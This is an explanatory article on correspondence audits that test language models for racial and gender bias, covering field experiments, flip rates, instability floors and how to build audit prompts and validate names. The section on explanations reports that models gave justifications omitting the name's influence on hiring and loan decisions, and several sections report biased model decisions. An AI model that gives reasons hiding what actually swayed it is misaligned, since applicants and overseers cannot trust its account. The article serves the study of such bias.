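# Correspondence audits for demographic bias in language model decisions

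## What is a correspondence audit of a language model?

A correspondence audit is an experiment that tests whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of their race, gender or another demographic attribute. The experimenter submits matched applications that differ only in a detail that signals the attribute, usually the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Social scientists and government agencies have used the method for about fifty years to study human employers, landlords and prosecutors. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, because organisations are trying them out for screening job applicants, recommending credit and sorting emergency patients.

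The unit of such an audit is a pair of prompts, a prompt being the text that a person or a program sends to the model. Here is an invented example:

> You are screening applications for an administrative assistant in Chicago. Emily Walsh has an associate degree, three years of experience at the front desk of a dental practice, and good spreadsheet skills. Should this candidate get a phone interview? Answer yes or no.

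A second request, sent separately, replaces "Emily Walsh" with "Lakisha Washington" and keeps every other word the same. The two prompts form a matched pair. The name is the cue, the part of the prompt that signals the group, and the candidate's other details are the base profile. If one name gets a yes and the other a no, the pair is discordant.

A single discordant pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model's answers vary by chance. Auditors therefore run many pairs and compute the gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model approves both candidates 560 times, neither 380 times, only Emily 40 times and only Lakisha 20 times. Emily's approval rate is 60 per cent and Lakisha's is 58 per cent, so the gap is 2 points, all of it from the 60 discordant pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can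 LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models a yes-or-no hiring prompt of this type, with 24,024 Black-white pairs for each model.

### Tests of human employers

Correspondence audits address a problem with ordinary labour statistics. Surveys show large differences in pay and employment between Black and white Americans, but employers see much more of an applicant than surveys record, so differences in hiring might reflect something the researcher did not see. One remedy was to send trained actors of different races to the same job interviews. Critics replied that coaching cannot make two people identical, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may unintentionally produce the result they expect. Written applications avoid both problems. British researchers were already using them to test employers in the 1970s and 1980s, although some of their matched applicants differed in education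 as well as in origin.

The best-known experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job-search websites, altered them, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two strong and two weak, and within each pair randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one and a distinctively white name to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people surveyed in public places in Chicago did not associate with the intended race.

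The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with white names and half with Black names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Applicants with white names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, while those with Black names needed to send about fifteen. A white name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight additional years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.29 percentage points for white names but by only 0.51 points for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

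Bertrand and Mullainathan recorded equal treatment of white and Black names at 88 per cent of the advertisements, mainly because 83 per cent produced no callback for anyone. Employers favoured white names at 8.4 per cent of advertisements and Black names at 3.5 per cent. This gap is clear across 1,300 advertisements, but anyone who had looked at only one, or even ten, would very probably have missed it.

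Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one white name in each pair, and spaced the pairs a day or two apart so that employers would not notice the test. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

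The gaps found in the two American experiments are fairly similar in percentage points but very different as ratios. White names brought 50 per cent more callbacks in the first experiment and only 9 per cent more in the second, because employers in the second contacted about three times as many applicants overall. Both measures are legitimate. Percentage points give the number of favourable decisions lost per hundred applications, while the ratio gives how much longer the disfavoured group must search. A comparison between a language model and "human bias" needs to use the same measure for both.

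Kline and colleagues could also examine individual companies, and found large differences that the averages hid. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A zero average can therefore mean equal treatment everywhere or opposite biases that cancel out. The same ambiguity arises when an auditor pools results from several models or occupations.

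### What a random name can establish

Randomly assigning names to résumés makes a difference in callback rates evidence that the names caused it. If applicants with Black names had also had weaker résumés, the gap could have come from the résumés. With random assignment across thousands of applications, the two groups of résumés are alike on average, and only the names differ systematically. An audit of a language model can also use the same base profile under both names, so that the two applications in every pair differ only in the name.

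The experiment identifies the effect of the name. Nobody can assign race at random, as the US National Academies point out in their work on measuring racial discrimination, so an experimenter can only vary the race an applicant appears to have. Names may also carry other information, especially about social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rates for individual first names and the education of the mothers who had chosen them. Kline and colleagues found no reliable differences between first names within the same race and gender. Both results suggest, but do not prove, that employers were responding mainly to race. Neither result shows how a language model responds to the same names.

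Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, which argues that it is a mistake to conceive of discrimination as the "treatment effect" of race on otherwise identical people. On this view, an experimenter cannot change a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. An audit can still show that a decision changed when the name did, which is enough to show that the model responded to something it should have ignored. Concluding that the decision changed because of race requires a further argument.

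Heckman and Siegelman showed in 1993 that even with identical résumés, an audit can measure a gap between two groups that the employer regards as equally good on average. This can happen if the employer believes that the qualities a résumé leaves out vary more widely in one group. Applicants from that group are then more likely to clear a hiring bar that is high relative to the résumé, and less likely to clear a low one. The gap can therefore point in either direction, depending on how strong the fictitious applicants are. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* sets out a correction, but it requires résumés that vary in characteristics affecting the decision, so an audit built on a single base profile cannot use it.

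### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

A correspondence audit measures unequal treatment of like cases. This closely matches the economist James Heckman's definition of discrimination, which the National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* records. Under that definition, discrimination occurs when an otherwise identical person is treated differently because of race or gender, and neither has a direct effect on productivity. The audit does not measure whether real applicants from different groups succeed at equal rates.

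An audit can find no gap even when real applicants from two groups are accepted at different rates. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) give the example of criminal records in *Systemic Discrimination*. If the police discriminate, equally qualified people from two groups will have records at different rates, and an employer who applies a race-neutral rule about records will then reject more people from one group. In an invented example, 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other have a record, and the employer rejects everyone who has one. Swapping the names changes no decision, so the audit finds a gap of zero, but 90 per cent of real applicants from the first group pass and 80 per cent from the second. The version published in 2025 also reports a field experiment that shows how racial discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring, which a test of one round cannot capture.

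In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate the real applicants, and compared the share of each group that scored above a given threshold. The racial group with the highest share changed with the threshold. Even a stable difference would have been hard to interpret, since one group might have been better qualified. To separate bias from differences in qualifications, they ran a correspondence audit, giving each real file a series of fictitious identities.

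Gaebler and colleagues explain why a clean result in such an audit is only limited reassurance. A system that deletes the applicant's name and pronouns before rating the file will pass any test that swaps names. But when the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas files, the differences between groups of real applicants hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. Conversely, a model that marks down one group may still produce equal success rates if that group's applicants are stronger. American law has separate doctrines for the two problems, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the National Academies draw a similar but broader distinction between differential treatment and differential effect.

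### When the decision-maker is a model

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious, which is why the field experiments needed varied layouts and days of waiting. A model that receives each request in a fresh session has no record of the last one. The auditor can submit the same profile under forty names in an afternoon and do it again the next day. (The model may still recognise from the wording that it is facing a test, a complication with no close parallel in a faxed résumé.)

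An audit also needs to run each prompt more than once, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then selects one. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the selection, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely word. In preliminary runs for the 2025 version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues found that at the default setting, ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on a five-point scale through chance alone. They wanted to detect differences of a tenth of a point. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but does not reliably eliminate it. Gao and colleagues treat answers at that setting as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that they are not, and note that two of the services they used to access their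 models added randomness they could not control. It is safer to design an audit on the assumption that answers can vary even at 0.

The auditor of a model also knows exactly what the decision-maker read, because the auditor writes every word of it. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not tell who else had applied for a job, or whether the person at the fax machine had looked at the name. But as Vohra and Ravikiran insist, an audit's result holds only for the interface and wording it tests, and an employer's software may give the same model quite different instructions.

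A biased model can also affect more applicants than a biased manager. Thousands of managers make human hiring decisions, so an applicant whom one company rejects unfairly may do better at the next. But many employers can use the same model. Gao and colleagues say that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI screening tools from Workday, a software supplier. If one model disfavours a group by 2 percentage points and processes a million applications from its members, the group loses 20,000 favourable decisions, and applying elsewhere does not help if the next employer uses the same model.

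An auditor also cannot assume that a model has simply absorbed the habits of human employers. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During this stage, called pretraining, the model can pick up whatever associations the text contains. Developers then use preference tuning to adjust the model towards answers that people prefer or that better fit a set of written principles. Gaebler and colleagues consider preference tuning essential for preventing openly discriminatory output, but think it may leave biases that are hard to predict. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that preference tuning is why the models they tested slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, the opposite of the racial pattern in the two field experiments.

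To audit a model, the auditor first chooses a decision, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, and a prompt that asks the model to make it. The auditor then assembles base profiles and cues, and checks that the model associates the cues with the intended groups, for instance by asking it to state each fictitious applicant's race and gender. Every cue is combined with every profile. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, combined 12 profiles with 40 names to get 480 applications for each kind of decision. The auditor sends each prompt in its own session, repeats the run to measure how much answers vary by chance, and records the decisions along with any refusals or unreadable replies. The auditor uses these records to calculate the gap and its margin of error. A careful auditor also plants an artificial gap of known size in the data to confirm that the analysis would find it, and reports the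 smallest gap the audit could have detected.

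## Why can a single conversation not reveal these biases?

A single conversation shows what a language model decided about one applicant, but not what it would have decided if the applicant had a different name. The biases that audits measure are usually gaps of a few percentage points, which hardly change the odds of any one answer. Running the case again under a second name is not enough to detect them, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Asking the model for its reasons is also unreliable, because its explanation often leaves out the influence of the name.

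### The comparison the user never sees

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. The candidate had about twenty years of military and government IT experience and a degree in electrical engineering. They told the model that the employer could interview only 20 of more than 200 applicants. The model's answer was yes when the résumé had the name Tamika Williams and female pronouns, and no when it had the name Todd Baker and male pronouns.

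A real Todd Baker would have seen only the rejection. He might have suspected that his name contributed to it, but he would have had no other decision to compare it with. An employer who uses the model every day sees many more decisions, but they are about people whose qualifications may differ.

The applicant could ask the model whether another name would have changed its answer, but the model would generate a reply without running the other case. To find out, someone has to submit the same application under the other name.

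### How little one answer reveals

Suppose a model approves 52 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. Out of 100 applicants from each group, it rejects 48 from the first and 50 from the second. If an observer initially thinks an applicant is equally likely to belong to either group, learning that the model rejected the applicant raises the estimated chance that they belong to the disfavoured group from 50 to 51 per cent (50 out of 98).

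The applicant usually wants to know whether the model is biased against her group. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the model approves 51 per cent of applicants from both groups and that it approves 50 per cent from hers and 52 per cent from the other. Her chance of rejection is 49 per cent if the model is fair and 50 per cent if it is biased. After one rejection, the probability that the model is biased rises from 50 per cent to 50 out of 99, or 50.5 per cent.

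Even with a larger gap between groups, a single answer is weak evidence. Karvonen and Marks's biggest average gaps were about 12 percentage points, which is large for an audit of this kind. If a model approved 56 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other, one rejection would raise an observer's estimate that the applicant belongs to the disfavoured group from 50 to only 56 per cent. A single answer becomes strong evidence only when the treatment is grossly unequal. With approval rates of 95 and 5 per cent, a rejection would raise the same estimate to 95 per cent.

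### The same prompt can produce different answers

A suspicious user can build a matched pair by submitting the same application again under a different name. Suppose the model approves a certain résumé 51 per cent of the time under the name Emily and 49 per cent of the time under the name Lakisha, and the two answers are independent. One pair then has four possible outcomes: the model approves both applications, neither, only Emily's, or only Lakisha's.

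| Emily | Lakisha | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.51 × 0.51 | 26.01% |
| No | Yes | 0.49 × 0.49 | 24.01% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.51 × 0.49 | 24.99% |
| No | No | 0.49 × 0.51 | 24.99% |

The two decisions differ in 50.02 per cent of pairs. They would differ in 50 per cent if the model approved each name exactly half the time, so a user learns almost nothing about bias from seeing a difference. The user learns only slightly more from its direction, which favours Emily 52 per cent of the time and Lakisha 48 per cent.

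When a model gives the same answer more consistently, a change in its decision after a name swap is more informative but also much rarer. If the approval rates for two names are 99 and 97 per cent, about three-quarters of the pairs with different decisions favour the first name. But the decisions agree in 96 per cent of all pairs, so a user who tries one pair will almost certainly see equal treatment.

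The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the model makes different decisions. To interpret it, auditors need to know how often the model changes its decision when the prompt stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this second rate the instability floor and show exactly how the two rates are related.

Let *p* be the probability of approval under the first name and *q* the probability under the second. Two independent runs under the first name disagree if the first run approves and the second rejects, or the reverse. Each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the floor for that name is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The floor for the second name is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two floors is

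*p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

A matched pair flips if the model approves the first name and rejects the second, or the reverse. The expected flip rate is therefore *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which multiplies out to

*p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². Hence

expected flip rate = average instability floor + (*p* − *q*)².

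In the example of Emily and Lakisha, the average floor is 49.98 per cent and the effect is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The name raises the flip rate by the square of the effect, which is 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. An effect of 10 percentage points would raise it by only one point. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, as Bellibatlu and colleagues stress.

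The formula also requires the floor for both names. Suppose a model approves a case 80 per cent of the time under the first name and 90 per cent under the second. Repeating the prompt with the first name changes the decision in 32 per cent of pairs, while swapping the names changes it in only 26 per cent. An auditor who had measured the floor for the first name alone would find fewer flips than they expected from chance alone, despite the 10-point gap in approval rates.

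The direction of the flips is much more useful than their number. The share of pairs that favour the first name, minus the share that favour the second, is *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − *q*, the gap itself. In the table, 26.01 minus 24.01 gives 2 points. But an auditor needs many pairs to estimate those two shares, and the number needed depends on the size of the gap the audit is meant to detect.

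### How large is the instability floor?

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much an automated clinical assistant's decisions varied when the patient description stayed the same. They used sixteen invented patient cases that included clear, intermediate and borderline decisions. For each case, a model assessed urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, reconsidered the patient, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran every case ten times on each of five models and, because of cost, six times on a sixth.

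Ten runs form 45 pairs. In the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs in a pair disagreed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7 per cent. The disagreement rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution over controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may be due to a vague question.

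| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |

The highest floor is more than nine times the lowest, and the models with these two floors are the two smallest of those whose size is public. The comparison is rough because each model ran at its own default settings, and the researchers could not see the settings of the two Claude models. It still shows that an auditor cannot use a floor measured on another system.

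The instability is also uneven, which an average floor does not show. The main model gave the same decision in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. A user who sees a single answer cannot tell whether that decision never varies or is close to a coin toss.

A small pilot for the same study shows how easily this could mislead an auditor. The researchers ran four cases once under each of several patient descriptions, scoring 24 decisions per description. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed six of the 24. Repeating the original description word for word changed five. Without the repeat, Bellibatlu and colleagues write, the six changes would have read as a first demographic finding. (They later discovered that they had reworded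 one of the original prompts, so even the five may not be pure chance.)

They tried two ways of reducing the floor. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer and cut it by 89 per cent in the fourth. But a further model, gpt-oss-20b, which they tested through a commercial service, still gave conflicting answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons at temperature 0. The model's word probabilities can shift slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the service is processing.

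The other method ran the main model five times and took the majority decision. This reduced its floor from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent, a cut of 39 per cent (margin of error 18 to 64 per cent). Extra votes lower the floor quickly where the model leans clearly one way and slowly where it is evenly split. But if an employer acts on the model's first answer, an audit of five-vote majorities tests a system that the employer does not use.

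In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the race and sex of patients in pain and recorded how often each of 17 models changed its assessment or treatment (the flip rate). The typical flip rate was only half a percentage point above the floor, and the largest was 4.2 points above it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models ignored the patient's identity, because the flip rate rises with the square of the effect. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift of about 7 percentage points would add only half a point to the flip rate. Young and Matthews's more useful evidence comes from 1,386 comparisons that tested the direction of any difference between groups. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests across the whole study.

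### Is a name swap at temperature 0 decisive?

Even without random variation in the answers, a single comparison cannot establish that a model treats a group differently. If a model's answers really are repeatable at temperature 0, and changing the name changes the answer, then the name must have caused the change. But this establishes only that one string of characters changed one answer to one prompt.

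A model can respond differently to one name than to others from the same group. In Young and Matthews's tests, the model Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate pain slightly lower for white men than for every other group when only a name signalled the patient's identity. The tests used two names for white men, and nearly all the difference came from one of them. On a ten-point scale, the model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only the name Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against white men.

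A decision can also depend on details unrelated to demographics. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested twelve models that choose from a fixed list of answers, most of them at temperature 0. They asked each question twice, swapping only the first two options, and this changed between 0 and 73 per cent of the choices, depending on the model. Yet when they shuffled the order of the questions and ran them again, only 0.52 per cent of about 1.19 million decisions changed. A decision can therefore be highly repeatable and still depend on a trivial detail. A single reversal after a change of name may show only that the model is sensitive to small edits.

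Testing at temperature 0 can also distort the size of an effect, because the model always gives the more probable answer, however small the margin. Suppose the probability of approval is 50.1 per cent with one name and 49.9 per cent with another. At temperature 0, the model approves the first and rejects the second every time, which looks like total discrimination. If the model sampled according to those probabilities, the gap would be 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose the probabilities are 90 and 60 per cent. At temperature 0, the model approves both, so swapping the names doesn't change the decision, although sampling would produce a gap of 30 percentage points.

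Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditing at the temperature the deployed system uses. If that temperature is 0, a decision that repeatably changes when the name is swapped shows unequal treatment of those two applications, and an applicant who lost a job because of it has a real complaint. A claim about how the model treats a demographic group still requires testing several names and many base profiles.

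### Explanations that leave out the name

Asking the model to explain itself may not reveal the bias either, even though many models write out their reasoning before answering. In the case of Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, the reasoning for Williams acknowledged that her experience was in government but described her core skills as transferable. The reasoning for Baker treated the same experience as a weakness. Both explanations criticized the résumé's layout, and neither mentioned race or gender. Each explanation would seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

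Karvonen and Marks checked whether this was typical. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o to justify their hiring decisions, and examined the conditions in which interview rates differed significantly between groups. They searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, whose developer had trained it to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, but it never acknowledged a demographic factor in its reasoning.

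Some of those 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, in which case there was no demographic influence to disclose in the reasoning. But chance alone would not favour the same groups so consistently. Karvonen and Marks also tested the influence of race and gender directly in four models whose internal workings they could access. They located patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the models made decisions. The gaps then usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, which suggests that the models' internal representations of race and gender helped produce them.

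Karvonen and Marks propose that a model's written steps are more likely to reflect how it reached an answer when it needs those steps to do the task. It may need them to solve a hard math problem, but it can judge a résumé without them, so its written reasoning may be a plausible justification for a decision that other factors have already shaped.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unstated biases more widely. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Another language model suggested attributes that might affect a decision and wrote two versions of each application to test them. The researchers counted a bias as unstated if the tested model favoured one version significantly more often in the discordant pairs and its reasoning cited the attribute as a factor in no more than 30 per cent of those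 pairs.

In one example, a single sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, even though the applicant's debts and income were the same in both versions. In one response, the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, and in the other, the applicant's good credit outweighed it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

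Karvonen and Marks found no mentions of race or gender in the models' reasoning, but Arcuschin and colleagues found more mixed results. For many combinations of model and attribute, they discarded an effect of race or gender because the reasoning cited the attribute too often for the effect to count as unstated. Their method may explain part of the difference. They used a language model to detect these citations, and it erred towards finding too many. Some of their applications also stated the attribute outright, which makes it easier to mention. Together, the two studies show that a user cannot take a model's silence about race as evidence that race had no effect, though they do not show that models always conceal demographic influences.

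Training a model to reason does not seem to solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, only one of which had been trained to reason. On loan decisions, 99 attributes significantly affected the reasoning model and 107 affected the other. The models' explanations cited 97.0 and 97.2 per cent of these attributes, respectively, often enough for the researchers to count them as disclosed and discard them. Each model left three attributes unstated, including race or ethnicity.

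An earlier experiment by James Chua and Owain Evans was more encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues report that reasoning models in that experiment acknowledged the influence of a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary models. But a planted hint is an obvious external signal, and the influence of a name may be harder for a model to put into words.

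Requiring a model to explain its decision does not reliably make the decision fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared hiring decisions with and without a written rationale in 18 models and found that the effect on bias varied by model.

### What one conversation can show

If a model writes that it is refusing a loan because of the applicant's religion, that one transcript is enough to show that the model gave a discriminatory reason. Repeated tests are still needed to find out how often it does so and how many decisions change as a result.

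A transcript can also show that the model has inferred a person's race from a name. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often makes this inference openly. In one response that Arcuschin and colleagues quote, it wrote that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a contribution to diversity, which is a stated demographic reason. In lending, it sometimes mentioned the background but dismissed it as irrelevant.

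How often a model's reasoning mentions race is a poor guide to how much race affects its decisions. In the hiring test, Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 percentage points. But Grok's reasoning mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of responses, while GPT-4.1's mentioned it in only 6 per cent, so a user who read one transcript from each would probably think Grok was more biased.

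## How is a set of audit prompts built?

A poor choice of decision, base profiles, cues or control comparisons can make an audit show a gap for a model that treats both groups alike, or miss a real one.

### The decision

The favourable answer needs to be obvious. An interview is clearly better for an applicant than a rejection, but a bed in intensive care is good only for a patient who needs one. In less clear cases, the auditor can ask people to judge. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three people decide which of two options was better for the person described in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, and the three agreed almost perfectly.

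The right answer must also not depend on the applicant's group, or unequal answers might be correct. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice models give users about health, salaries and the law. It keeps only medical questions whose answers do not depend on race or gender, and its salary questions include the job, location, education and experience.

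Finally, the prompts have to describe cases that the model could decide either way. A model that accepts or rejects everyone shows no gap between groups, whatever its biases. Suppose a favoured name multiplies the odds of approval by 1.2. An applicant with a 50 per cent chance of approval rises to 54.5 per cent. But an applicant with a 5 per cent chance rises only to 5.9 per cent, and one with a 99 per cent chance rises only to 99.2 per cent.

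To find borderline cases, the auditor can run each candidate profile ten times without a name and keep those the model approves two to eight times. At temperature 0 the answers barely vary, so the auditor needs profiles that run from weak to strong in steps small enough for some to fall near the model's cut-off. A gap measured only on borderline cases will usually overstate the average gap among real applicants, because many of them are clear acceptances or rejections, so the auditor should report how she selected the profiles.

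Keeping some clear-cut profiles can also be useful. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) include both qualified and unqualified candidates, so their audit can detect when the system wrongly demotes a qualified candidate or wrongly promotes an unqualified one.

### The base profiles

Real applications contain the detail that a deployed model would see, but they also contain clues about who wrote them. Young and Matthews cite a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés without names still revealed demographic identity. If a real résumé mentions a women's engineering society, giving it a man's name creates a mismatch, and the model may respond to the mismatch.

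Synthetic profiles avoid this problem, and language models can write them cheaply. But a model asked for a "Black version" of a résumé may change the qualifications too, so Yashwant and colleagues generate a neutral résumé first and add one demographic detail in a separate step. For a name audit, writing each profile once and having an ordinary program insert the names is safer still. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using different model families to write and judge the résumés, since a model may rate text in its own style more highly.

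An audit needs many different profiles, because a model may respond to a name in one kind of case but not in another. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their 12 profiles per type of decision are few to generalise from. Rewording the same cases does not solve this problem. Tonneau and colleagues produced 4,440 medical prompts by combining 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care, so the prompts cover only 185 cases.

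Every profile should appear under every demographic group. Suppose an auditor has 25 strong profiles, which the model approves 70 per cent of the time, and 25 weak ones, which it approves 30 per cent of the time. If she splits them between two groups at random, one group might get 14 strong and 11 weak profiles, and the other 11 strong and 14 weak. The approval rates would then be 52.4 and 47.6 per cent, a gap of 4.8 percentage points, even if the names had no effect. If each profile appears under both groups, the two sets are equally strong and this gap disappears.

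### The cue

An auditor can signal a group in several ways, and each of them changes something else as well.

| Cue | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "The applicant is a Black woman" | The prompt looks more like a fairness test |
| Name | Lakisha Washington | Apparent class, age or nationality |
| College | Howard University, a historically Black university | Apparent quality of the education |
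| Dialect | "I done had" for "I have had" | Grammar and formality |
| Earlier conversation | Past chats with a user from the group | Length, topic and tone |

A stated label is the clearest signal, but developers may have trained the model to be careful when it sees one. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with 14 models, one of which they later excluded. They either stated the race and gender of the people in a dilemma or hid the same facts in a logic puzzle that the model had to solve. The information turned models against an option that was good for the person described more often with the puzzle than with the label, by 4.4 percentage points, while changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The difference remained when they counted only correctly solved puzzles.

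This shows that a test with stated labels can miss harmful decisions, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden gap between groups. White people and men also fared worse in the puzzle version, so part of the change may come from the puzzle itself. Three of the models changed in the opposite direction.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) signalled identity through habits and characteristics. In their example, a small Llama model from Meta declined to answer a question about a person when the prompt used the label "Muslim" or the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the prompt said the person prayed five times a day. They asked 110 people what each of 140 cues suggested and kept the 60 that drew substantial agreement. No cue for race met that standard, which helps explain why audits of racial bias still rely heavily on names.

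### How researchers validate names

Researchers usually start with official records. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses first names from North Carolina's voter registrations and assigns a name to a combination of gender and ethnicity only if the association reaches 90 per cent.

Records of who has a name don't show what other people infer from it. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence audits that used names to signal race, fewer than one in five of which had tested how people perceived the names. He selected 200 first names from New York birth records and asked 7,881 people which race or ethnicity, if any, they associated with some of them. People perceived the Black first names as Black 75.0 per cent of the time without a surname, 82.5 per cent with a typically Black surname such as Washington, and 66.5 per cent with a typically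 white one such as Walsh.

When the surname was typically Black, more than 95 per cent of respondents perceived DaShawn and Tanisha as Black, but fewer than 65 per cent perceived Bria and Jasmine as Black. An auditor who used Jasmine as a Black name would therefore often compare two applicants whom readers took to be white.

A check can be smaller than this. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* showed 31 names to 100 Americans and used 24 that at least 80 per cent of respondents had classified correctly.

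An audit should also check what the language model infers from the names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked models directly what its names suggested, and the answers agreed with the intended race and with a human panel. Tonneau and colleagues instead put a first name in a line before the user's question and asked the model to infer the user's race from the whole prompt. GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black only 9 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B did so only 5 to 11 per cent of the time. The models could answer "Unknown", so these figures may understate how much the names conveyed. Still, an audit that finds no gap may have used names that conveyed little about race to the model. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no reliable gaps between names, note that they did not measure how well their models perceived the names.

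### What else a name signals

Class is the hardest signal to separate from race. In the New York records, about 92 per cent of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, and the share was about the same for Jabari. But only 12.8 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis's respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8 per cent of the time if they came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 per cent of the time if they came from the quarter with the most educated. An auditor who picks the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to suggest a poorer background too, but avoiding those names weakens the racial signal.

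Models differ in how strongly they associate Black names with lower status. In *AgentFairBench*, one model made this association for 93 per cent of the Black names and another for none, while the human panel made it for 56 per cent. A difference between two models' racial gaps could therefore partly reflect how they associate names with class. However, a model can link a surname to an elite university without favouring it in a later decision, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. An audit can test for the influence of class by including Black names from both ends of the class range. If only the lower-status names produce a gap, class is probably part of the explanation.

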